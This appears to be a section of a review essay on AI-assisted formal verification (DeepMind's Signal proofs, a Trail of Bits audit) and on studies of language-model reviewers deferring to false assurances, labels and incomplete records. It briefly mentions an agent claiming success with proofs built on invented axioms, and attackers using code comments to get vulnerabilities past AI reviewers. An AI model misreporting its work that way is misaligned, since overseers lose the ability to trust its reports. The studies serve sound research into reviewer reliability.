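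According to DeepMind's description, quoted by Schneier (2026) in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI*, researchers and several AI models translated Signal's security goals into formal specifications, and human experts reviewed every one. Agents wrote the proofs in Lean, a language whose checker confirms each step. Agents then audited the result and flagged about one percent of it for people to look at again.

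The proofs run to about 6.5 million lines, but nobody has to read them because Lean has checked them. They rest on about 26,000 lines whose correctness Lean cannot check. These lines state the security properties and define what each processor instruction does. They make up only 0.4% of the total, but would fill 520 pages at 50 lines to a page. A mistake in them could do the same damage as one of the axioms in the CryptoProver campaign.

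DeepMind found no new flaws in the code it covered. That result would mean little if the specifications were so weak that faulty code could also satisfy them. According to VPNLab's *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* (2026), the researchers tested for this by putting two real, long-fixed bugs back into an isolated copy of the code. Both times, the agents produced a machine-checked proof that the altered code was insecure. This is much better evidence than a failed attempt to prove the code secure, since agents can fail to find a proof even when one exists. The proofs show that the specifications exclude those two bugs, but two known bugs are too few to indicate how many unknown ones the specifications would exclude.

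The proof also covers less than the phrase "Signal is verified" suggests. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) explains that DeepMind verified a harness, a program built around the code for one-to-one sessions and messages, not all of libsignal. The proof doesn't cover group chats, the phone apps, key generation, or leaks through timing or power use. The proofs also assume that the cryptographic building blocks are sound. A proof about curve25519-dalek could help justify such an assumption if it concerns the same version of the library and its contracts match what the Signal proofs assume.

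News coverage dropped some of these limits. VPNLab lists among its sources a 9to5Mac article headlined "Google DeepMind analysis proves Signal and WhatsApp encryption is secure". WhatsApp uses the Signal protocol, but the proof did not cover its software. Descriptions of the proof also differ on its size. The one-line summary of DeepMind's announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), gives over three million lines, while the passage that Schneier quotes from the announcement gives over six million. The summary may date from an earlier draft, and the difference does not affect whether the proofs are valid.

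### Proofs within a wider audit

DeepMind concentrated on proving that code is secure, whereas the security firm Trail of Bits used proofs as one of several tools for finding faults. Its client, Miden, develops a virtual machine that runs a program and produces a cryptographic proof that the run was correct. The machine's core library contains cryptographic routines written in the machine's own assembly language, for which almost no tools existed.

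*Auditing in the age of (good enough) AI* (Dahlgren, 2026) describes how the firm prepared. Over six months, AI agents built code editor support for the language, a decompiler that turns the assembly code into readable pseudocode, a program for automatic analysis, and a model of the virtual machine in Lean. The auditors designed the decompiler for only part of the language because they wanted its output to be correct, and some procedures are too irregular to translate reliably. Claude planned and programmed the tools, and OpenAI's Codex reviewed the code. After each new feature, agents decompiled a random set of procedures and compared the results with the originals.

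These tools found real security faults. In one, the library used an unchecked value from the prover (the party that runs the program), so a malicious prover could have forged signatures and stolen money from account holders. The work in Lean also produced 95 machine-checked proofs that cover a large component of the core library.

Those 95 proofs depend on the Lean model matching the real virtual machine. If the model treated a single instruction differently, a proof might hold for the model but not for the machine that handles people's money. DeepMind's work depends in the same way on its definition of the processor's instructions. Trail of Bits has published its model, so other engineers can look for such differences, which they could not do if the audit report only said the library was correct.

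Dahlgren reports faults as well as proofs, so the account is more useful to a client than a list of proved statements alone. However, it comes from the firm that did the audit.

### A sign error in three mathematics papers

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an internal AI model, with progress on 372 mathematics problems. The verification status of the results varied. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on.

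Chen (2026) reports in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* that OpenAI warned in the notes accompanying the release that some of the findings without formal proofs might contain errors, and that the degree of verification varied from result to result.

It is unclear whether the three withdrawn manuscripts came with machine-checked proofs. If they didn't, the error is an ordinary slip of the kind OpenAI had warned about. If they did, the formal version must have covered only part of the argument or stated something different from the text, since Lean would reject a step that fails because of a wrong sign. The case would then resemble the transposed SSH key. The withdrawal also doesn't show who or what had reviewed the manuscripts before publication.

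Three out of 722 is 0.4%, but this counts only problems found within a day, so it isn't an error rate. One wrong sign led to the withdrawal of three papers, which illustrates how an error can spread through results that build on one another, just as one false axiom can invalidate many proofs.

### How a clean report can affect its reader

People caught the invented axioms and the assumed obligations because they went looking for problems. Someone who receives a clean report, or sees the word "verified" on a product, may look less carefully. An AI reviewer could then do harm even if everything it reports is true. (Language models may also defer to a favourable verdict, which is a separate problem.)

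An example with invented numbers shows how large the effect would have to be. Suppose there are 100 specifications with one fault each, and an engineer who reads them alone finds 60 of the faults. An AI reviewer that goes first finds 40 and gives the other 60 specifications clean reports. What happens next depends on how carefully the engineer reads those 60:

| How the engineer reads after a clean report | Faults the engineer adds | Total found |
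|---|---|---|
| As carefully as before (finds 60%) | 36 | 76 |
| Less carefully (finds a third) | 20 | 60 |
| Half as well as before (finds 30%) | 18 | 58 |

In the last row, the engineer and the AI reviewer together find fewer faults than the engineer would alone. The first row is probably too optimistic even for a careful reader, because faults that an AI reviewer misses may also be harder for people to see.

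To measure how a clean AI report affects readers, an experimenter has to use documents with faults the AI reviewer missed, show the report to a randomly chosen half of the readers, and compare how many faults each half finds. A satisfaction survey like the one at STOC can't measure this. The experimenter should also record how long people spend on each document, because saving hours might be worth a few missed typos, but not a missed error in a security claim.

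How carefully a reader needs to check verified work depends on how it was verified. When Lean accepts a proof, the reader can skip its 6.5 million lines and use the time to check the 26,000 lines that Lean doesn't verify. If an AI reviewer then reports no faults in those 26,000 lines, the reader has less reason to skip them, because nobody has checked the AI's verdict step by step.

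## Reviews made beside a favourable verdict

Suppose the owners of the token specification send it to an AI reviewer with the audit report, which includes the sentence "We verified the token calculation and found no errors." The reviewer can still apply the formula to the rule and find that the tokens have 80 bits of strength instead of 128, or it can accept the audit's verdict. Deference is the tendency to accept a supplied verdict instead of checking it.

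Material for review usually comes with such hints. Code is usually submitted with its author's name, a description of the change and automatic test results, and a revised document may come with reviews of earlier versions. People may read less carefully after a clean report, and several 2026 studies measured whether language models do the same.

### Less willing or less able

A reassuring cue can make a reviewer less willing to report any fault, or less able to tell a faulty document from a sound one. An experimenter needs documents of both kinds to distinguish these effects. Suppose a reviewer sees 100 faulty and 100 sound documents (the numbers are invented):

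| Reviewer | Faulty documents flagged | Sound documents flagged | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the cue | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| Less willing | 45 | 15 | 30 |
| Less able | 45 | 35 | 10 |

Recall falls from 60% to 45% in both cases, so recall alone cannot show which effect occurred. The less willing reviewer also raises half as many false alarms, and its user could probably recover the lost findings by asking for less certain ones too. That would not help with the less able reviewer, whose flags are now a poor guide to which documents are faulty.

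In an early experiment, reported in *Can Large Language Models Be Trusted Paper Reviewers?*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2025) added exaggerated sentences about a paper's contribution to its abstract and conclusion. GPT-4o scored each version five times, and the average rose from 85.8 to 88.4 out of 100. The experiment used only one paper, two of the five scores for the altered version were still 85, and a difference this small could be chance. The researchers also planted no fault in the paper, so the higher score doesn't show that the model would have missed one.

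### Authors, tasks and earlier verdicts

Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) used both faulty and sound code in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*. Their main test set comes from PrimeVul, a public collection that pairs vulnerable C and C++ functions with their repaired versions. They gave eight models the same 435 pairs and changed only the text around the code.

In one comparison, they attributed the code either to a principal security engineer who had worked on Google's Project Zero team or to a newly hired junior developer. In another, the prompt mentioned either the benefit of correctly identifying safe code or the damage that a missed vulnerability can cause. In a third, it stated that an automated analysis had marked the code "SAFE" or "VULNERABLE". The table shows how many percentage points higher recall was with the alarming version than with the reassuring one:

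| Model | Author | Task | Earlier verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 13 | 36 | 9 |
| LLaMA 3.3 | 18 | 35 | 41 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 17 | 20 | 25 |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 22 | 26 | 28 |
| Mistral Small 3 | 24 | 30 | −9 |
| GPT 5.2 | −4 | 21 | −9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1 | 14 | 28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 | 20 | 4 |

A negative number means that the model found more vulnerabilities with the reassuring version. All the differences in the table are statistically significant except the small one for Claude's response to the author. The supposed author still had some influence on Claude, which flagged 12 vulnerable functions only when told that a junior developer had written them, and 15 others only when told that the expert had.

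The gap reflects both verdicts, so its size doesn't show the effect of the favourable one alone. Compared with a neutral prompt, the label "SAFE" lowered recall by 18 points for Qwen3 Coder Next and 12 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. When the prompt instead stated that the code had passed its pre-merge security checks, recall fell by only 5 and 2 points. For both models, an explicit verdict therefore had a larger effect than a passed check that only implied one. GPT 5.2's recall hardly changed with the label "SAFE" but fell by 9 points with "VULNERABLE".

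The task description had the strongest effect. Mentioning the benefit of correctly identifying safe code lowered recall by 25 points on average, while mentioning the damage from a missed vulnerability made almost no difference. In another test, asking the models to look for violations of secure coding guidelines raised recall by 16 points compared with the neutral prompt. This fits the evidence from research papers that models find more errors when asked specifically to look for them.

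The cues, which Shahriar and colleagues compare to a volume knob, mostly made models more or less likely to flag any function, whether vulnerable or repaired. When a model flagged one percentage point more of the vulnerable functions, it also flagged almost exactly one percentage point more of the repaired ones.

However, it is hard to conclude that ability was unaffected. Precision stayed between 49% and 55% in every condition, and random guessing would have given 50% because half of the functions were vulnerable. The models could barely tell vulnerable functions from repaired ones to begin with, so they had little ability to lose. The answer format may have contributed, because it limited each explanation to ten words.

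A model could also reach a correct verdict for a wrong reason. GPT 5.2 changed its verdict on nine vulnerable functions from safe to vulnerable when told that an expert had written them. It identified the problem in two of the nine, was partly right about two more, and gave a wrong explanation for the other five. In one case it warned of a dangling pointer that did not exist.

Earlier verdicts shifted recall by an average of 17 points for vulnerabilities that require reasoning, such as tracking a value or the state of a program, and by 10 points for those with a recognisable pattern. The conflict between 80 and 128 bits in the token specification also takes reasoning to find, so an audit's verdict might affect the search for it more than the search for a plain mismatch between 32 and 64 symbols, though the study did not test specifications.

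A numerical score can influence a reviewer in the same way as a label. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, asked eight models to grade 20 texts from 0 to 5. Some prompts described the text as a revision and included an earlier score, which the researchers had chosen at random from below the pass mark of 4. Seven models gave lower grades in response to these prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lowered its grades by 0.71 on average, and the share of texts it passed fell by 22 percentage points.

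The effect was much smaller for code reviews, averaging 0.05 points compared with 0.28 to 0.34 for summaries, creative writing and factual answers, but the test included only five code reviews. The study shows that earlier scores affect how models grade, but all of those scores were unfavourable, so it didn't measure the effect of a favourable one.

### Names, comments and tool reports

Names inside the code can also serve as cues. Susan, Arusoaie and Lucanu (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-Based Static Analysis for Secure Smart Contract Development*, tested 15 models on 176 smart contracts, programs that run on a blockchain and often handle money. They left out the most expensive models. The contracts came in nearly identical pairs, one with a particular fault and one without.

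In the original files, file or function names often revealed which fault to look for. After the researchers renamed contracts, functions and variables to remove these clues, balanced accuracy (the average of recall and the share of sound contracts that a model clears) fell by about 8 percentage points.

That drop shows that the names helped, but they were unusually strong clues, because programmers don't normally name a function after its own vulnerability. The researchers also removed helpful names rather than adding misleading ones, so the study doesn't show whether a function called "verifySignature" would pass review if it didn't verify signatures. They set out to study comments as well as names, but the changes they describe are mostly to names.

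The evidence on whether code comments can mislead AI reviewers is mixed. *Can Adversarial Code Comments Fool AI Security Reviewers* (Thornton, 2026) tested misleading comments on a benchmark of 100 samples and, according to the summary in *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026), found no significant effect on frontier models. This is encouraging, but a test of that size could miss an effect of a few points. Other researchers have found that attackers can use the text around code to get vulnerabilities past AI reviewers.

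Susan and colleagues also gave the models reports from Slither, a static-analysis tool that inspects code without running it. Balanced accuracy rose by 3 points with a simple prompt and 4 points with a longer one. The models also agreed with Slither more often. With the report, a version of Qwen3 produced about four and a half times as many findings that matched Slither's. The longer prompt told models to try to disprove Slither's findings, but many instead produced plausible justifications for them.

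The increased agreement may be a sign of bias, as the researchers believe, but accuracy also improved, and a reviewer should agree more often with a tool that is right. To identify deference, an experimenter has to know which of the tool's statements are false and compare how often reviewers agree with those and with true statements about the same code.

### True and false notes about the same code

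Liu and Gao made that comparison. They wrote a static analyser for C and C++ that lists risky operations in a function. Its notes on each operation list the conditions that always hold when the program reaches it, and what the function fails to guarantee. For example, a function that reads an item from a list should first check that the item's position is not negative. A note might record that this check is on line 11, or that it is missing.

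The main experiment used 187 pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions from PrimeVul. The code stayed the same and the notes varied:

| Notes supplied | Functions |
|---|---|
| None | 374 |
| All true notes | 374 |
| True notes about operations affected by the repair | 189 |
| True notes about other operations | 183 |
| False assurance that a missing check exists | 83, all vulnerable |
| False alarm that an existing check is missing | 97, all repaired |

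A model could recognise every false note by reading the function. Across the experiments, the researchers used 916 pairs and ran 16,572 audits with eleven model configurations from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu AI and Moonshot AI.

True notes hardly helped. For the two configurations that received all of them, accuracy rose by only 2 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The effect of false notes depended on what they claimed, as the results for the first four configurations show. Each cell gives the result with true notes about the relevant operations, followed by the result with false ones:

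| Configuration | Vulnerable functions flagged, with a false assurance | Repaired functions cleared, with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| deepseek-chat | 75% → 64% | 67% → 79% |
| deepseek-flash, with reasoning | 87% → 90% | 37% → 55% |
| deepseek-v4-pro, with reasoning | 97% → 83% | 29% → 32% |
| qwen-plus | 88% → 87% | 31% → 39% |

When given a false assurance, deepseek-chat missed ten vulnerable functions that it had flagged with true notes, and flagged one that it had missed with true notes. deepseek-v4-pro had a similar drop in detection, but it was tested on only 29 vulnerable functions and the drop is not statistically significant. False alarms made the models less likely to flag a function. When a note wrongly claimed that a check was missing, the models often looked for the check, found it and cleared the function.

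The researchers then tested seven more models. False assurances caused the share of vulnerable functions flagged to fall by 19 percentage points for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, 14 for Qwen3.7-flash and 13 for Qwen3.7-max. The changes for the other three were not significant. False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy in any of the eleven configurations.

Accuracy can hide deference in a model that flags nearly everything, because a false alarm can hardly push it any further. Liu and Gao therefore also measured how far each kind of false note moved verdicts towards its own claim:

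Δ_assurance = P(safe | false assurance) − P(safe | true notes)

Δ_alarm = P(vulnerable | false alarm) − P(vulnerable | true notes)

A = Δ_assurance − Δ_alarm

For the seven later models, false assurances raised the share of "safe" verdicts by 11 points on average, and false alarms lowered the share of "vulnerable" verdicts by 6. The mean asymmetry A, which would be zero if models followed both kinds of note equally, was 0.16, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.10 to 0.24. The researchers wrote down this hypothesis and the analysis before they ran the seven models, which makes the result more convincing, although no outside party recorded the date.

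A change in willingness alone would not produce this asymmetry, so the conclusion Shahriar and colleagues drew from general labels doesn't carry over to specific claims that a model can check. Accepting a false assurance looks more like a loss of ability. The statement "this position is checked" is true only of the repaired function, not the vulnerable one, so a reviewer that checks the statement learns exactly how the two versions differ, while a reviewer that accepts it has no reason to treat them differently.

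### Why assurances escape scrutiny

The models' written answers suggest an explanation. An automatic search of the answers found that deepseek-chat disputed 80% of false alarms but only 28% of false assurances. When given an alarm, models typically quoted the check they found at the line in question, but they often repeated an assurance as fact and moved on to another part of the function.

To test whether false assurances are harder to refute because a reader has to establish that something is absent, Liu and Gao asked deepseek-chat to check each claim in a separate request. It refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms, so in most cases it could recognise a false assurance but had not tried to. It rejected only 2% of true assurances but 45% of true warnings.

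Difficulty still plays some part. Among 57 pairs of functions, the model refuted every false alarm in 48 of the repaired versions but refuted every false assurance in only 36 of the vulnerable ones. Models had similar trouble with missing rules in network standards, where they also had to notice that something was absent.

Qwen-plus was an exception at first. It disputed false assurances more often than false alarms, and the assurances did not mislead it in the main experiment. On a different set of functions, however, they lowered its detection rate from 89% to 78%. A small sample can therefore make a model look immune when it isn't.

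Telling a model to be careful did not reliably solve the problem. In the main experiment, presenting assurances as claims to verify raised deepseek-chat's detection rate on code with false notes from 64% to 82%. On new functions, the rate rose only from 38% to 45%, which could be chance. Printing the cited line of code beside the note made no difference, even though the line contradicted the note.

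A separate checking step worked better. One request checked the notes against the code, and a second did the audit with a list of the claims the code contradicted. On functions reserved for a final test, deepseek-chat's detection rate rose from 54% to 66% when the notes contained false assurances and did not change when the notes were true. For qwen-plus, the rate rose from 78% to 84%, which was not statistically significant. During development, listing the refuted claims helped more than silently removing them.

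The false notes were deliberately made up, and real tools' mistakes may be subtler. Each model saw a single short function without the code around it, and most worked without extended reasoning. The study did not test models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google as auditors, so it can't show how far those companies' models defer to such notes.

### A record with missing entries

Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, studied a more ordinary source of false reassurance, a list with missing entries. They used RFCs, the Internet standards documents. A newer RFC can replace an older one, and the RFC Editor records these replacements. Someone can quote an old RFC correctly and still be wrong because it is no longer in force.

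The researchers tested language models as judges of answers that had already been written. Each question asked which document specified a certain subject on a certain date, and the answer cited one RFC. They took 48 replacements from the official record and built four matched items around each:

| Item | Example of the cited document | Situation on the date in question | Is the answer correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
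| Fault | RFC 2821, on email | RFC 5321 has replaced it | No |
| Control | RFC 5321 | It is in force | Yes |
| Date control | RFC 2821 | RFC 5321 does not exist yet | Yes |
| Decoy | RFC 6810, on RPKI | RFC 8210 has updated it without replacing it | Yes |

The fault and the date control contain the same answer and differ only in the date. The decoy comes from a different pair of documents and identifies judges that reject an older document whenever a newer one is beside it.

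A pilot experiment showed why these items matter. Qwen 2.5 32B caught 42 of the 48 faults, about as many as much stronger models, but it also objected to 43 of the 48 date controls, which were correct. It readily rejected old documents but could barely tell whether they were out of date.

In the main experiment, the judges received the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents. The researchers removed any sentence in the abstracts that revealed the replacement, so the judges had to infer it. In most conditions, the judges also received a line from a record giving the cited document's status. A judge earned credit for a fault only if it gave replacement as the reason.

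With a correct record, Gemma 4 26B caught 47 of the 48 faults and the other three judges caught all 48. We can learn little about the judges from this, because a simple program that looks up each document would also have caught every fault.

The researchers then deleted 24 of the 48 replacements from the record, so that it wrongly listed those documents as "in force". The judges had the same texts as before. The table shows how many of these 24 faults they caught:

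| Judge | Texts only | "In force" | "No replacement recorded" | Record called unverified | Record called incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

With the faulty record, Gemini missed 23 of the 24 faults, Gemma missed all 24, and GPT-5.5 and Claude missed 15 each. In 75 of these 77 misses, the judge passed the answer without reporting any problem. No judge caught a fault with the record that it had missed without the record.

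The third column of numbers is particularly relevant to audit claims. "No replacement recorded" is true of the incomplete record, but when shown it, the judges caught far fewer faults than they did from the texts alone. The audit's sentence about the token calculation could have a similar effect, since a reviewer might take it as a reason not to compare the result with the security claim.

### When warned, judges caught more and raised more false alarms

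The models recovered most of their lost catches when the prompt described the record as an unverified note or warned that it might omit replacements. The improvement is statistically significant for Gemini and GPT-5.5. Claude recovered seven of its eight lost catches, but with so few cases the result is not significant. Gemma recovered at most five.

False alarms returned as well. This table shows how many of the 48 decoys each judge wrongly treated as replaced or not yet published:

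| Judge | Texts only | "In force" | Record called unverified | Record called incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8 | 0 | 10 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 | 4 | 9 | 7 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The record was correct about every decoy, and the warning mentioned only missing replacements. Shah and colleagues conclude that the judges probably stopped trusting the record and relied on the texts, instead of comparing the two for each answer.

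However, the warning did more than make Gemini more willing to flag documents. Gemini's catch rate rose by 88 percentage points and its false-alarm rate by 13, whereas the two rose almost equally in the study of code by Shahriar and colleagues. With the warning, Gemini could again distinguish most replaced documents from those that another RFC had only updated. Whether the extra catches justify the extra false alarms depends on the collection. If nearly all of its older documents are still in force, even a low false-alarm rate could produce more wrong flags than right ones.

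Some of the false alarms are also debatable. All four judges, for example, flagged the decoy about RFC 6810. The official record lists that document as in force, but RFC 8210 defines a newer version of the same protocol, and a reader could reasonably prefer to cite it.

The judges may have detected some conflicts that they had no way to report. In a follow-up test, the researchers let them state that the record and the texts disagreed. Gemini chose this option for 14 of the 24 faults, Gemma for three, GPT-5.5 for two and Claude for none. A form that offers only fixed reasons can therefore prevent a model from reporting an inconsistency it has found, but this explains most of the unreported faults only for Gemini.

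Even without a record, the judges seem to have relied partly on close resemblance as evidence that one document had replaced another. Every decoy they flagged had nearly the same title as the newer document. When a replacement had a different title, GPT-5.5 caught 13 of 15 and Gemma only two. Resemblance is often a good guide for RFCs but could fail for contracts, where an amendment may look nothing like the original.

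The sample is small, and the choice of deleted entries matters. In the pilot, which used a different selection, Claude still caught 10 of the 11 faults it had caught from the texts. The researchers therefore repeated the main comparison with a second random selection, which shared 12 entries with the first. All four judges again caught fewer faults with the record, and none caught a fault it had missed without it. Over the 36 distinct replacements, the catch rate fell by 81 percentage points for Gemini, 61 each for GPT-5.5 and Gemma, and 31 for Claude. The results strongly support a decline for these judges and documents, but not a ranking of the judges.

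### When deference is reasonable

A judge isn't necessarily wrong to trust an official record. The prompt gave no hint that entries were missing, and the correct record raised all four judges' catch rates to nearly 100%. It also eliminated false alarms on the decoys for three of them.

A reliable source deserves weight when a reviewer is unsure. Suppose a reviewer reads a function and thinks it has a 60% chance of being vulnerable. A tool that correctly classifies 95% of vulnerable functions and 95% of sound ones then declares it safe. If the tool's mistakes are unrelated to the reviewer's, the chance of a vulnerability falls to about 7%, and the reviewer should probably change its mind. If the tool correctly classifies only 60% of each kind, the chance falls only to 50%.

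The counts from Shah and colleagues allow a rough estimate of what share of a record's entries can be missing before a judge would catch more faults without the record. If each judge treats recorded and missing replacements as it did in the test, the limit is about 7% for GPT-5.5, 11% for Gemini, 33% for Gemma and 37% for Claude. These estimates rest on few cases and ignore the false alarms that the record prevents. They illustrate that the better a judge does from the texts alone, the more complete the record must be before deferring to it helps.

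It is harder to judge whether a reviewer should consider who wrote the code. If experts write fewer vulnerabilities, a reviewer could reasonably require somewhat stronger evidence before flagging their code. Shahriar and colleagues object that a closer look at a junior developer's sound code should not produce more false alarms, and that an expert's name does not remove a vulnerability. Their second point is stronger, because when the code carried an expert's name, the models often missed vulnerabilities they had found without it.

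A reviewer has less excuse for accepting a claim that it can easily check. Each false assurance in the study by Liu and Gao concerned code that was in the prompt, so the model could have read the relevant line and did not have to estimate how reliable the tool was.

An AI reviewer that adopts the audit's verdict also defeats the purpose of a second opinion, because the client receives a second favourable report without a second check. If the first report is wrong, as when an agent claimed success with proofs that rested on invented axioms, the second makes the client more confident without providing any new evidence.

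A reviewer can give a more independent opinion if it doesn't see the earlier verdict until it has given its own. Liu and Gao tried this during development by having deepseek-chat audit each function before it saw the notes. The model then made better use of true notes, and accuracy rose by 5 points. Detection with false assurances rose by only about 5 points, much less than with the separate checking step, so an independent first reading did not stop the model from accepting false notes afterwards.

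Anyone who uses a record in this way can test for deference by deleting some known entries and counting how many of the affected faults the reviewer still catches. Shah and colleagues recommend this over testing with a correct record, because a reviewer that only copied a correct record would score the same as one that read the documents.
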